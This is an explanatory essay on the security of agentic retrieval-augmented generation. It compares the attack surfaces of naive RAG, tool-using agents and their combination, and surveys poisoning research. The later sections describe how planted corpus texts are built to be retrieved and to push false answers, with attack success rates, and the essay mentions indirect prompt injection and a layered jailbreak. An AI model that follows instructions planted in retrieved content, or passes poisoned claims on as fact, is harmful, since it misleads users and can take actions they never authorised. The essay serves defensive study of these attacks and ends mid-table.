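# Agentic RAG and its combined attack surface: what it inherits from retrieval and from tool-using agents

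## The three systems: naive RAG, tool-using agents and agentic RAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer from external documents. The model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned from text in training, stay fixed afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as subjects such a model cannot answer questions about. Further training often doesn't solve this, because it requires access to the parameters and can degrade the model's existing abilities. RAG, a term Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the model unchanged and adds the relevant text to its input when a question arrives.

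A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it picks a tool, such as a calendar or a mail client, reads the result and picks the next step. Agentic RAG combines retrieval with such an agent, which decides when, where and for what to search and often has other tools. All three systems can put text that a stranger wrote in the model's input, which gives an attacker an entry point. People use the name "agentic RAG" for quite different systems, so whether it has more exposure (more open routes from an entry point to a harmful effect) than retrieval and tools have separately depends a lot on the system.

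### Naive RAG

Naive RAG retrieves passages once for each question and then generates one answer. Before any questions arrive, software splits the corpus into passages, often with a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words) and some overlap. An encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together.

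When a query q arrives, the same encoder E turns it into an embedding too, and a similarity function σ scores it against every document. The usual choices for σ are the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and cosine similarity, which divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors. The retriever R returns the k documents with the highest scores. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the two stages as:

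R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1, …, N

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here D is a corpus of N documents, P is the developer's instruction prompt, and F is the language model that generates the answer y.

Suppose that embeddings have two entries instead of the usual hundreds. By dot product, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8), 0.80 against one at (1, 0) and 0.60 against one at (0, 1). With k = 2, the model receives only the first two passages. The scores don't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a central weakness of retrieval, which ranks passages by relevance without considering trustworthiness. Sparse retrieval, which scores passages by the words they share with the query, has the same weakness.

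Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, built a naive RAG system for an experiment. It has about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages of roughly 100 words each and a retriever called Contriever, which ranks them by dot product. The software pastes the top ten passages into a prompt and calls GPT-5-mini once. It cannot retry a poor query. More elaborate pipelines rewrite the query first, reorder the results or run several rounds, but their designer still fixes the steps in advance.

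### Tool-using agents

An agent's route takes shape as it runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into six steps:

1. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user.
2. It may fetch passages from a RAG database.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do next.
4. It generates a tool call, a piece of text with the tool's name and parameters.
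5. Ordinary software executes the call.
6. The result, or observation, joins the agent's context, and the loop returns to step 2.

When a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Thursday, the model writes a call to the calendar's lookup function, which returns a list of free slots. The list is added to the model's context, and the model writes a second call to change the booking. Once the calendar confirms the change, the model writes a closing sentence to the user. The model only writes text throughout, and the software around it runs the calls with whatever permissions the developer has granted.

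The retrieval step is optional in this scheme, and many agents have no corpus. In every agent, each observation becomes part of the input for the next choice. In the calendar example, the list of free slots determines which booking the agent makes, so anyone who can write to the calendar has some influence over the agent's next action.

### Agentic RAG and its four configurations

Tang and colleagues call RAG agentic if the model decides at run time whether to retrieve, what to look for, which source to use and when to stop. If the designer fixes this control flow in advance, the system is a pipeline, even if it retrieves repeatedly. IRCoT, for example, retrieves passages, generates some reasoning, uses that reasoning as the next query and repeats, but it counts as a pipeline because a prewritten rule controls the loop. According to *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026), developers commonly give the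 model control by exposing the retriever as a tool that it can call any number of times.

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge"), give a formal version. At step t the agent holds a working memory Mₜ, which starts out containing only the user's query. A policy π, in practice the language model with its prompt, picks an action aₜ on the basis of Mₜ. The action is a retrieval, a piece of reasoning, a call to some other tool, or STOP. If the agent retrieves with a query q′, the result oₜ joins the memory:

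aₜ ~ π(· | Mₜ), and after a retrieval Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

After STOP, the model generates the answer from everything in memory. The retriever receives q′, which the model composes from a memory that may already hold retrieved passages, whereas in naive RAG it receives the user's own query q. A retrieved document can therefore affect what the agent searches for next, as well as what it answers.

Mishra and colleagues require four properties: a loop under the model's control, queries that the model generates at run time, a retriever that the model calls as an explicit function, and a working memory that lasts through the loop. They exclude systems such as FLARE, which looks something up whenever the model's confidence in its next words drops, since nothing there plans a search. The definition does not settle which other tools the agent has. Korn's agentic system meets it with two read-only tools,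 one that returns the top ten passages for a query and one that fetches a single document by its identifier. An assistant that also sends email meets it just as well. At least four configurations fit under the name:

| Configuration | What the agent can read | What the agent can change or send |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | The organisation's corpus | Nothing beyond its answer to the user |
| Search plus open web access | The corpus and any public web page | No records, though each web request reaches an outside server |
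| Search plus tools that act | The corpus and whatever its tools return, such as emails or tickets | Emails, tickets, bookings, files |
| All of these plus persistent memory | All of the above and its own saved notes | All of the above and what it will retrieve in later sessions |

Persistent memory is text that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in a later one, whereas the working memory Mₜ serves a single task. Mishra and colleagues point to frameworks such as MemoryBank and MemGPT, and note that retrieval-based memory works much like RAG, with the agent's own history as the corpus.

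Results for one row of the table may not hold for another. In Korn's comparison of naive and agentic RAG, the agents could only search, so it does not show what happens when an agent also has access to a mailbox.

### A company assistant

One example covers all of these cases. A company gives its staff an assistant that can search a shared document store, read and send mail from the employee's mailbox, open web pages, and create or update helpdesk tickets. In its fullest form, it also keeps notes between sessions. Removing the notes, web, mailbox and ticket access leaves a search-only agent, and replacing that agent's loop with one fixed retrieval makes it naive RAG.

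The sources differ in who can write to them:

- **Document store:** staff write most of it, contractors can upload files, and a nightly job copies in manuals from suppliers. Korn lists the corresponding routes for an attacker: an edit to a wiki page, an upload to a shared repository, or a break-in at an upstream source.
- **Mailbox:** anyone who knows the address can add text to it.
- **Web:** anyone can publish a page.
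- **Tickets:** customers open them through a public form, and staff and the assistant add to them.
- **Saved notes:** only the assistant writes these, but it draws their content from everything else it has read.

An outsider who can write to one of these places, for example by emailing the company, can seldom do more than add content. Tran and colleagues call this insert-only access and treat it as the realistic assumption for a corpus, where the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete the existing ones.

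Wang and colleagues class an agent's system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool observations as untrusted, and RAG content as partly trusted, since most of the work they reviewed assumes that the corpus is clean. The company assistant does not fit this scheme neatly, because its document store is a RAG corpus but the search results reach the model as tool observations. The same manual from a supplier would therefore count as partly trusted in a naive pipeline and untrusted in an agent. Who can write to a source is a better guide to how far to trust it than which component delivers it.

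### Instructions and data in one stream

It matters more who can write to a source because the model doesn't keep what it reads separate from what it should do. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one continuous stream of tokens that contains system instructions, user queries, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. In many RAG systems, the developer writes a template with gaps, and software inserts the retrieved documents into them. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) calls the resulting boundary between instruction and data "purely textual", so the model has to infer from the text which parts carry authority.

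Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries solve SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database engine separately, so the engine can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whatever their origin, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

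One partial substitute is to label each part of the stream with a role and train the model to rank the roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, ranks the system message first, then the developer's message, the user's message and, last, tool results. Each role's instructions, taken in that order, narrow the set of possible responses, and the model should ignore any that would leave the set empty. Read literally, this rule allows the model to follow an instruction in a tool result whenever nothing ranked above it conflicts. That is looser than the principle in Ye and colleagues' account that a model should use outside content but never obey it. Training in *IH-Challenge* raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, which still leaves some failures. *ASIDE* (2025) instead tries changing the architecture, rotating the embeddings of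 data tokens to set them apart from instruction tokens.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two separate. Let g(s, d) be the model's output for an instruction s and data d, and let x be a short extra command. Their separation score is the expected difference between g(s, x + d), with the command among the data, and g(s + x, d), with the command among the instructions. A model that simply concatenated its inputs would produce the same output in both cases and score zero. In one of their 9,160 test items, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. Phi-3 judged the sentiment and added that a group of crows is called a murder, while two Gemma models only judged the sentiment. None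 of the models they tested separated instructions from data well. Those models are two years old, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful because the extra commands are harmless, and a model's training to refuse dangerous requests therefore cannot inflate its score.

Perfect separation would also have a drawback. Wang and colleagues stress that agents often have to take directions from what they read, such as a configuration file. If an employee tells the company assistant to work through the onboarding checklist in the document store, the assistant should follow the instructions in the checklist. It should not follow the same instructions in a stranger's email. The difference is what the employee authorised, which the assistant can't determine from the wording of the document.

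### Knowledge poisoning and indirect prompt injection

An attacker who can write to the document store can plant a false claim or a command. Suppose the store has a page with the correct closing time for the staff canteen, three o'clock. In knowledge poisoning, the attacker changes the time on the page to two o'clock. When an employee asks when the canteen closes, the retriever returns the page and the assistant answers "two o'clock". The model answered from the retrieved text, as the developer intended, but the text was wrong.

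In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the closing time unchanged and adds the request about crows at the bottom of the page. If the assistant gives the right time and then remarks that a group of crows is a murder, it has followed the page's author instead of the employee. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes the attack by how the instruction enters, which is through the retrieval pipeline rather than the user's query. With a more capable assistant, the added request could be about the mailbox instead.

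The two attacks need different remedies. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would ignore the request about the crows but still report the wrong closing time, because a false claim is data, not an instruction. Careful fact-checking of the corpus would catch the wrong closing time but could miss the request, which is neither true nor false. Both attacks work only if the retriever returns the page, which may be why the literature uses terms loosely. Tran and colleagues use "malicious document injection" for both kinds of planted page, while *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines retrieval poisoning as planting documents that the retriever is likely to return, whatever they contain.

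Tools make the distinction less clear. Suppose a page in the store wrongly lists the catering team's ticket queue as the one for building repairs. When an employee reports a broken lamp, the assistant looks up the queue and files the ticket with the caterers. This is still knowledge poisoning, because the page contains a false claim but no command, and the assistant follows only the employee's instructions. But the harm is now an action in another system, where the employee may never look.

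## What "strictly more exposure" means, and the argument for it

Surveys of agent security tend to assume that agentic RAG inherits every weakness of retrieval and of tool use and adds its own. Testing that assumption requires a way to compare the attack surfaces of two systems, which software security researchers developed in the 2000s.

### Attack surface in software security

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing counted opportunities for attack to tell whether a new release of a system is more secure than the old one. A count of known bugs would miss the ones nobody has found, and a count of security bulletins would ignore how each owner has configured the machine. Their score is the weighted total of all instances of 20 Windows features, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and services that run with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web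 server scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after they applied a standard security checklist.

Howard and colleagues limit such comparisons to systems with the same operating environment and the same threat model, which rules out ranking Windows against Linux. A single total can also mislead. With equal weights, a machine with ten open sockets and no guest accounts gets the same score as one with ten guest accounts and no open sockets, but an attacker would approach them quite differently.

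Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, restated the idea in terms of sets. They define a system's attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of methods, meaning functions that receive data from outside the system (entry points) or send data out of it (exit points).
- C is the set of channels through which outsiders connect to the system.
- I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files that persist between runs and that the system shares with outsiders.

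In the company assistant, the methods include the functions for searching the document store and sending mail. The channels include the mail connection and the public ticket form, and the data items include shared documents and tickets. The function for sending mail is part of the attack surface even if no outsider can call it, because data leaves through it.

System A has a larger attack surface than system B if

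M(A) ⊇ M(B), C(A) ⊇ C(B) and I(A) ⊇ I(B),

and A has at least one method, channel or data item that B lacks. Manadhata and colleagues prove that, everything else being equal, the potential attacks on A then include all the potential attacks on B and at least one more. By a potential attack they mean any sequence of actions in which the system takes input or produces output. The proof is short. An extra method doesn't disable any of the old ones, so every sequence that B allows can still happen in A. The extra method also appears in at least one sequence that B does not allow.

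This comparison leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, if one assistant has a mailbox but no ticket form and another has a ticket form but no mailbox, neither counts as having the larger attack surface.

The phrase "attack surface" has since spread well beyond these definitions. Professionals understand it in different ways, so Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Attack Surface Definitions*. Manadhata and colleagues apply "entry point" to the function that receives data. For language models, it is more useful to apply the term to the place where an attacker puts the text, such as the document store, because a single search function can return text by a hundred authors.

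### Surface, path, success rate and impact

A surface is a list of places and connections, and an attack path is a complete route from one of those places to a harmful effect. Howard and colleagues describe a flaw in the Windows component that displays HTML. An attacker could reach it through the browser with a web page, or through the mail program with an HTML email. Restricting HTML email closes only the second of these paths.

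The success rate of a path is the share of attempts that work, and its impact is how much damage a successful attempt does. Suppose someone plants a request in a supplier's manual, and the company assistant retrieves the manual and closes a helpdesk ticket that should have stayed open. The document store is part of the attack surface, and the route from the manual to the closed ticket is a path. If four attempts in a hundred work, the success rate is 4%. The impact might be that a broken lamp is repaired a day late.

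Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A better model might cut the attack's success rate to 1% without closing the path. If the company starts using the same tickets for gas leaks, the impact rises even though the software hasn't changed. Removing the assistant's permission to close tickets closes the path, whatever the success rate was.

Exposure is the set of open paths. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* defines risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, so a long list of open paths is not evidence of high risk. A low success rate in an experiment is also not evidence that few paths are open.

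### What the claim requires

Let P(X) be the set of attack paths open in system X. Agentic RAG has strictly more exposure than its parts if

P(agentic RAG) ⊋ P(naive RAG) ∪ P(tool-using agent).

Agentic RAG has strictly more exposure if it has every attack path of both naive RAG and a tool-using agent, plus at least one that neither has. Having more paths than either system alone isn't enough, because a company that runs the two with no connection between them would already meet that weaker standard.

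The claim also fails if the combination closes even one path, however many new ones it opens. A combination that gains six paths and loses one has five more than its parts had together, but it does not have strictly more exposure, because neither set of paths contains the other.

### An illustrative count

A small example shows where the new paths would come from. In it, naive RAG has three entry points: the user's query, the corpus and the retriever, which an attacker might tamper with directly. An attack can have two harmful effects, a wrong answer or the disclosure of corpus text to a user who should not see it. Pairing each entry point with each effect gives 3 × 2 = 6 possible paths.

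The entry points of a tool-using agent with no corpus are the query, the output of its tools, and the tool descriptions. These descriptions tell the model what each tool does, and an outside supplier may have written them. The harmful effects are a wrong answer, an unauthorised action, and data sent outside the system, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 paths. The two systems share one path, from the query to a wrong answer, so the union has 6 + 9 − 1 = 14 paths.

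The combined system has five entry points and four effects, which allow up to 5 × 4 = 20 paths. The table shows where each path comes from.

| Entry point | Wrong answer | Disclosure of corpus text | Unauthorised action | Data sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Both | Naive RAG | Agent | Agent |
| Corpus | Naive RAG | Naive RAG | **New** | **New** |
| Retriever | Naive RAG | Naive RAG | **New** | **New** |
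| Tool output | Agent | **New** | Agent | Agent |
| Tool description | Agent | **New** | Agent | Agent |

Four of the six new pairs run from retrieval to the agent's powers. The corpus and the retriever can each lead to an unauthorised action or to data being sent out. The other two pairs run from tools to the corpus. A ticket written by a customer, or a misleading tool description, could lead the assistant to quote a confidential page to an employee who isn't allowed to read it.

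In general, if E₁ and E₂ are the entry points of the two parts and F₁ and F₂ are their effects, the number of new pairs is

|E₁ \ E₂| × |F₂ \ F₁| + |E₂ \ E₁| × |F₁ \ F₂|,

where E₁ \ E₂ means the entry points that only the first part has. Here that is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. New pairs appear only if one part has an entry point that the other lacks and the other has an effect that the first lacks.

Twenty is an upper bound on the number of paths at this level of detail, not a measure of risk. Some pairs may have no working route. For example, if nobody outside the company can edit a tool description, an outsider has no path that starts there. The count also leaves out some increases in the impact of existing pairs. The agent could already send data out before it had a corpus, but afterwards that data can include confidential documents. This is still an old pair in the table.

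The count also depends on how entry points are labeled. An agent receives its search results as tool output, so one could list the corpus and tool output as a single entry point. The combined system would then have 16 pairs, its parts would have 13 between them, and the number of new pairs would fall from six to three, even though the software had not changed. Checking whether one set of paths contains another is more meaningful than comparing how many paths each contains, but the result still depends on how finely one describes a path.

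### The three-premise argument

The case for strictly greater exposure has three premises:

1. The entry points of naive RAG and of the tool-using agent survive the combination.
2. The combination closes no path that was open in either part.
3. Joining the two creates at least one new path.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows, because the second makes the combined set at least as large as the union and the third adds a path that the union lacks. The survival of the entry points is a reason to expect that the old paths remain open, but it doesn't guarantee that they do, since an attacker may still be able to plant a document even if everything that happens to it afterwards has changed.

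The argument closely resembles the theorem of Manadhata and colleagues, and it also depends on everything else being equal. Recent surveys usually state the conclusion with less care about that condition. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, write that agentic AI "vastly enlarges the attack surface". They draw on more than 20 studies and industry reports, and include a table that matches eight kinds of entry point with seven attacker goals. Such a catalogue is good evidence that existing entry points remain and that new paths exist, but weak evidence that no path has closed, because it would not include an attack that stopped working once a developer added an agent.

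*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* comes closer to an argument. It holds that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface, and that a series of individually permitted actions can cause harm. It also divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tool execution, and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If the theorem is right, a safeguard that inspects tool calls would not detect a false passage in the corpus, and the old poisoning path would remain open. But the theorem covers only detection, and an agent might avoid repeating a false passage by finding a better source, without detecting any attack.

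According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey*, retrieval "introduces" one group of risks and tool-using agents "add" another. This wording presupposes that no risks are removed. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime* (2026) describes a surface that "shifts" from the components developers assemble in advance to the data and tools an agent picks up while running. A shift can remove exposure as well as add it, so this description is compatible with rejecting the strict claim.

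### Do the old paths stay open?

The theorem applies when someone adds a part to a system, but developers who build agentic RAG often replace a part instead, removing the fixed pipeline and giving the model a search tool. If the old retriever compared embeddings and the new tool searches by keyword, attacks that relied on tampering with the encoder no longer work. An attacker could tamper with the keyword search instead, so the pair "retriever to wrong answer" remains in the table, even though the specific path through the encoder is closed. The more specifically paths are described, the easier it is to find one that the combination has closed.

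A fair comparison must also hold data and permissions equal. Suppose a company replaces a naive document assistant with an agent that can also read employees' mail. The new system has more exposure, but mailbox access would add exposure to any software. To isolate the effect of combining the parts, one would compare the new system with a naive RAG tool over the document store and a separate agent that handles mail and tickets, which together have the same data and permissions as the new system.

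Even when the RAG tool and the agent are separate products, an employee can carry text from one to the other. In the earlier example, a planted page lists the caterers' ticket queue as the one for building repairs. An employee could read that in the RAG tool's answer and then tell the agent to file the ticket there. If the employee counts as part of the system, the path from the planted page to a misdirected ticket exists before anyone joins the products. Joining them removes the employee's chance to notice the mistake, which could raise the success rate a great deal without opening a new path.

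Extra components can also hinder an attacker. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cascade* that many published jailbreaks, prompts that make a model break its safety rules, work on a single model but may fail in a pipeline where, for example, one model rewrites the user's prompt and another screens the result. They did get a jailbreak past both safeguards by combining it with a software flaw and a hardware fault. But an attacker who can cause hardware faults is far more powerful than one who can upload a file, and Howard and colleagues require the same threat model on both sides of a comparison. The extra models may well have blocked the weaker attacker.

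One could reply that the rewriting and screening models are defences a developer could also have added to naive RAG. This is a good reply for those two models, but it works less well for behaviour that comes with the agent itself, such as searching again when the first results look doubtful. There is evidence that poisoning succeeds less often when an agent controls the search.

A lower success rate does not close a path, though, because the premise is usually understood to count a path as open whatever its chance of success. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so almost anything that reaches its input has some chance of influencing what it writes. A combined system therefore closes a path only if it cuts the flow of data altogether. The premise then holds for nearly every system that keeps its old sources, and a developer learns very little from it. If a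 path instead counts as open only when, say, at least 1% of attempts succeed, experiments can refute the premise, and it may be false.

### When joining adds nothing

The formula for new pairs also shows where the third premise fails. Consider an agent that can only search and answer the user. If its developer writes the tool descriptions and outsiders cannot change them, it has three entry points (the query, the corpus and the retriever) and two effects (a wrong answer and disclosure), which give the same six paths as naive RAG. A third effect could arguably be added, because an attacker could keep the agent searching and run up the bill. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the general problem "Denial of Cash". Even so, this would add much less exposure than the ability to send mail.

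New paths also require information to pass between the parts. If a company puts a document assistant and a mail agent behind the same login page but never passes text from one to the other, the combined system still has only the 14 paths of the union. Agentic RAG normally passes text between its parts through the agent's working memory, but software can restrict this. If the part that reads the corpus cannot call the mail function or influence the part that calls it, the path from the corpus to an outgoing email disappears.

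### How secure parts can be insecure together

In the count, each part already had paths of its own, but computer scientists have shown that even two parts with no leaks can leak once connected. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) raised this problem for systems that handle secrets.

Noninterference is a strict standard of confidentiality. Divide the users of a system into high-level users, who may enter secrets, and low-level users, who must not learn them. The system satisfies noninterference if nothing the high-level users do affects what the low-level users see. For a deterministic system, this means that for every sequence of inputs w,

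low(w) = low(purge(w)),

where purge(w) is the same sequence with the high-level inputs deleted and low(·) is what the low-level users see. For systems that make random choices, researchers use related standards. One of them requires that whatever a low-level user sees is compatible with any secret inputs.

Two counting machines show how the failure can happen. Machine A receives secret messages and sends out a random number of secret messages. At some point it publicly announces "stop", followed by whether the total number of secret messages received and sent was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages received, because the random number sent could have made the total odd or even however many came in. Machine B works the same way, except that it waits for A's "stop" before making its own announcement.

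When the two machines are connected, each one's secret output becomes the other's secret input, while A still receives secret messages from outside. Both machines count every message that passes between them, but only A counts the outside messages. The random messages that hid each total now appear in both totals, so they cancel out when the announcements are compared. If the announcements match, the number of outside messages was even, and if they differ, it was odd. Anyone who hears both announcements therefore learns something about the secret input, although neither machine leaks anything by itself.

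Whether two systems keep a security property when combined can depend on how they are connected. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) compares a cascade, in which one system's output feeds the next, with feedback, in which the second system's output also returns to the first. If two systems satisfy generalised noninterference, a version of noninterference for systems with random choices, their cascade does too. With feedback, the result depends on the details of the two systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback.

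Naive RAG resembles a cascade because nothing returns to an earlier step, whereas an agent's loop is a form of feedback. This difference is a reason to doubt that testing the retriever and the tools separately can show that agentic RAG is safe.

However, the theory does not prove that agentic RAG is less secure, because its theorems apply to parts that meet an exact standard, and a language model that sometimes obeys the text it retrieves does not. Feedback doesn't always break a security property either. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) described a stronger property, restrictiveness, that holds for a combined system if it holds for each part. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a way to compose systems that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

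The company assistant can fail in the same way. Its search tool shows documents only to employees, which is safe as long as the output stays with them. Its mail tool sends only what an employee has typed, so it is safe as long as nobody else can supply the text. When an agent connects the two, the mail tool sends text that came from the search tool, which breaks both assumptions. Neither tool could leak documents on its own, because the search tool couldn't send them out and the mail tool had no access to them.

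### More paths and expected harm

Someone who accepts that the combination has strictly more exposure may still ask whether it does more harm. For each path i, let nᵢ be the number of attempts in a year, pᵢ the success rate and cᵢ the damage from one success. The expected harm is then

H = Σ nᵢ pᵢ cᵢ.

Suppose attackers try to poison a naive RAG system 100 times a year, half the attempts work, and each success does one unit of damage, so H = 50. A company then replaces the system with an agent, and the success rate of poisoning drops to 20%, which reduces the damage from poisoning to 20 units. But the agent also opens a new path from the corpus to the mailbox, which attackers try 100 times a year with a 2% success rate. If each success on this path does 5 units of damage, the path adds 10 units and H falls from 50 to 30. If each success does 50 units, the path adds 100 and H rises to 120.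 These numbers are invented, but they show that whether H rises depends on success rates and damage per success, which a count of paths leaves out.

Manadhata and colleagues run into the same difficulty with their own metric. They weight each entry point by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of gaining access. A system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores higher than a system with one entry point of weight 999, although they concede that the first is intuitively more secure. They do not expect such extremes in comparisons of similar systems. But giving a system that could only answer questions the ability to send mail may be such a case, because that one function can outweigh everything already there.

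In their metric, they also conservatively assume that every entry point has an exploitable flaw, because the chance of one is hard to estimate. Exposure in agentic RAG is worth tracking for a similar reason, even when measured attack success rates are low, since a rate measured against this year's attacks may not hold against next year's.

An attacker will concentrate on the path that offers the most damage for the effort. If the old paths still succeed as often and do as much damage, adding new ones can't make the attacker's best option worse, and may improve it. Combining retrieval with tool use can reduce expected harm only if it makes the old attacks fail more often, or do less damage, by enough to outweigh the harm the new paths add.

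## Attacks that come with retrieval

Researchers have studied the corpus more than the other two entry points to naive RAG, the user's query and the retriever. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted the literature on RAG security by topic in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and data poisoning was the largest category, at 28.4%.

### The two conditions for a poisoned text

A false page in the corpus has no effect until it reaches the model, and even then the model may not rely on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned this into two conditions. In the earlier notation, R is the retriever, D the corpus, F the model and P the developer's prompt. If an attacker plants a text d′ to get the false answer a to a question q, the conditions are:

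d′ ∈ R(q, D ∪ {d′}) and F(q, {d′}, P) = a

The first condition, retrieval, requires d′ to rank among the k passages that the retriever returns. The second, generation, requires the model to give the false answer when d′ is its only context. The model usually receives d′ alongside other passages, but Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to produce it when other passages are present.

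The two conditions can conflict. A page that just repeats the question about the canteen's closing time would rank very high, but it contains no time for the model to report. A page that mentions a two o'clock closing in passing might never rank high enough. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from one part that matches the question and another that states the false answer. They also tested what each part does alone, using a set of factual questions called Natural Questions:

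| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved places | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but gives no answer | 100% | 3% |
| States the false answer, with nothing added to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Does both | 96% | 97% |

The middle row shows that poisoning can succeed without taking every place. The part that matches the question isn't always necessary either. On HotpotQA, a second set of questions, the false statements alone took 99% of the places and succeeded every time, presumably because they were already close enough to the topic.

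### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add texts to the corpus but could not read it or query the model. In the harder version of their test, the attacker also had no access to the retriever. They used three corpora with about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, chose 100 factual questions for each, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to every question. They planted five texts per question. With PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

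A program scored these attacks by checking whether the model's output contained the false answer. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions results by hand, the attack's success rate rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2 but fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. The automatic scoring therefore slightly overstates the attack's success for some models.

The model reads only the five passages that the retriever returns, so five planted texts can fill every place, even in a corpus of 2.7 million. If five planted pages say that the canteen closes at two o'clock and all five outrank the genuine page, the model cannot answer "three o'clock" from the text it receives. Most of these trials therefore measured what a model does when nearly all its evidence is false. When Zou and colleagues set the retriever to return more than five passages, the attack succeeded less often because the extra places went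 to clean texts.

This also explains why a larger corpus gave little protection. On a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items. Most of the extra passages were about other subjects, so they didn't compete for the five places.

Access to the retriever's parameters made little difference on average, although attackers could often get it. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example, uses a publicly available retriever by default. The attacker does need a good guess at the question, but it doesn't have to match exactly. When an LLM reworded the Natural Questions items, success dropped only from 97% to 87%. Each set of five texts targets one question, so an attacker who wants to mislead users on a hundred subjects has to plant hundreds of texts. Tran and colleagues describe an attempt to reduce this number, UniC-RAG, which groups similar questions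 and optimises a small set of texts to cover them all. How well it works depends on whether the attacker's sample of questions resembles what users ask.

### One text per question

Five planted pages are easier to notice than one, and an attacker may not be able to get that many into the store. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from Natural Questions and counted the relevant passages among the top five in a clean corpus. Most questions had fewer than three, so five poisoned texts easily outnumber the correct evidence, whereas a single text may be contradicted by several passages.

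The CorruptRAG paper compared attacks limited to one planted text per question. On Natural Questions, the version of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever succeeded in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on which of four OpenAI models generated the answer. A planted instruction to give the false answer succeeded in 67% to 85%, and the paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, in 85% to 97%.

CorruptRAG's text asserts a false answer and describes the correct one as out of date, which gives the model a reason to discount the other four passages. A single page can then outweigh the majority, and Zhang and colleagues found similar success rates when the retriever returned 30 passages instead of five. The attack still counts as knowledge poisoning because the text is a false claim about other documents, not a command. One of the attack's two versions uses a language model to rewrite the claim as a more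 natural passage, which can also affect related questions.

To write such a text, the attacker must know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the system for it beforehand. This is easy with a public chatbot, but a supplier who can get a manual into the company assistant's document store has no account to ask from. The supplier does, however, already know the facts about its own products.

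### More correct passages, fewer successes

The results above come from corpora with few correct passages on each question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also tested corpora with more. They ran 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets, and expanded each corpus to a medium and a large version by adding correct passages on the questions under attack. The retriever returned five passages to GPT-4o-mini. Five of the researchers also worked on CorruptRAG.

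The table gives the attack success rates on Natural Questions, with the share of the five retrieved places that the poison took in brackets.

| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| CorruptRAG, basic version | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |
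| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% (75%) | 3% (6%) | 2% (2%) |

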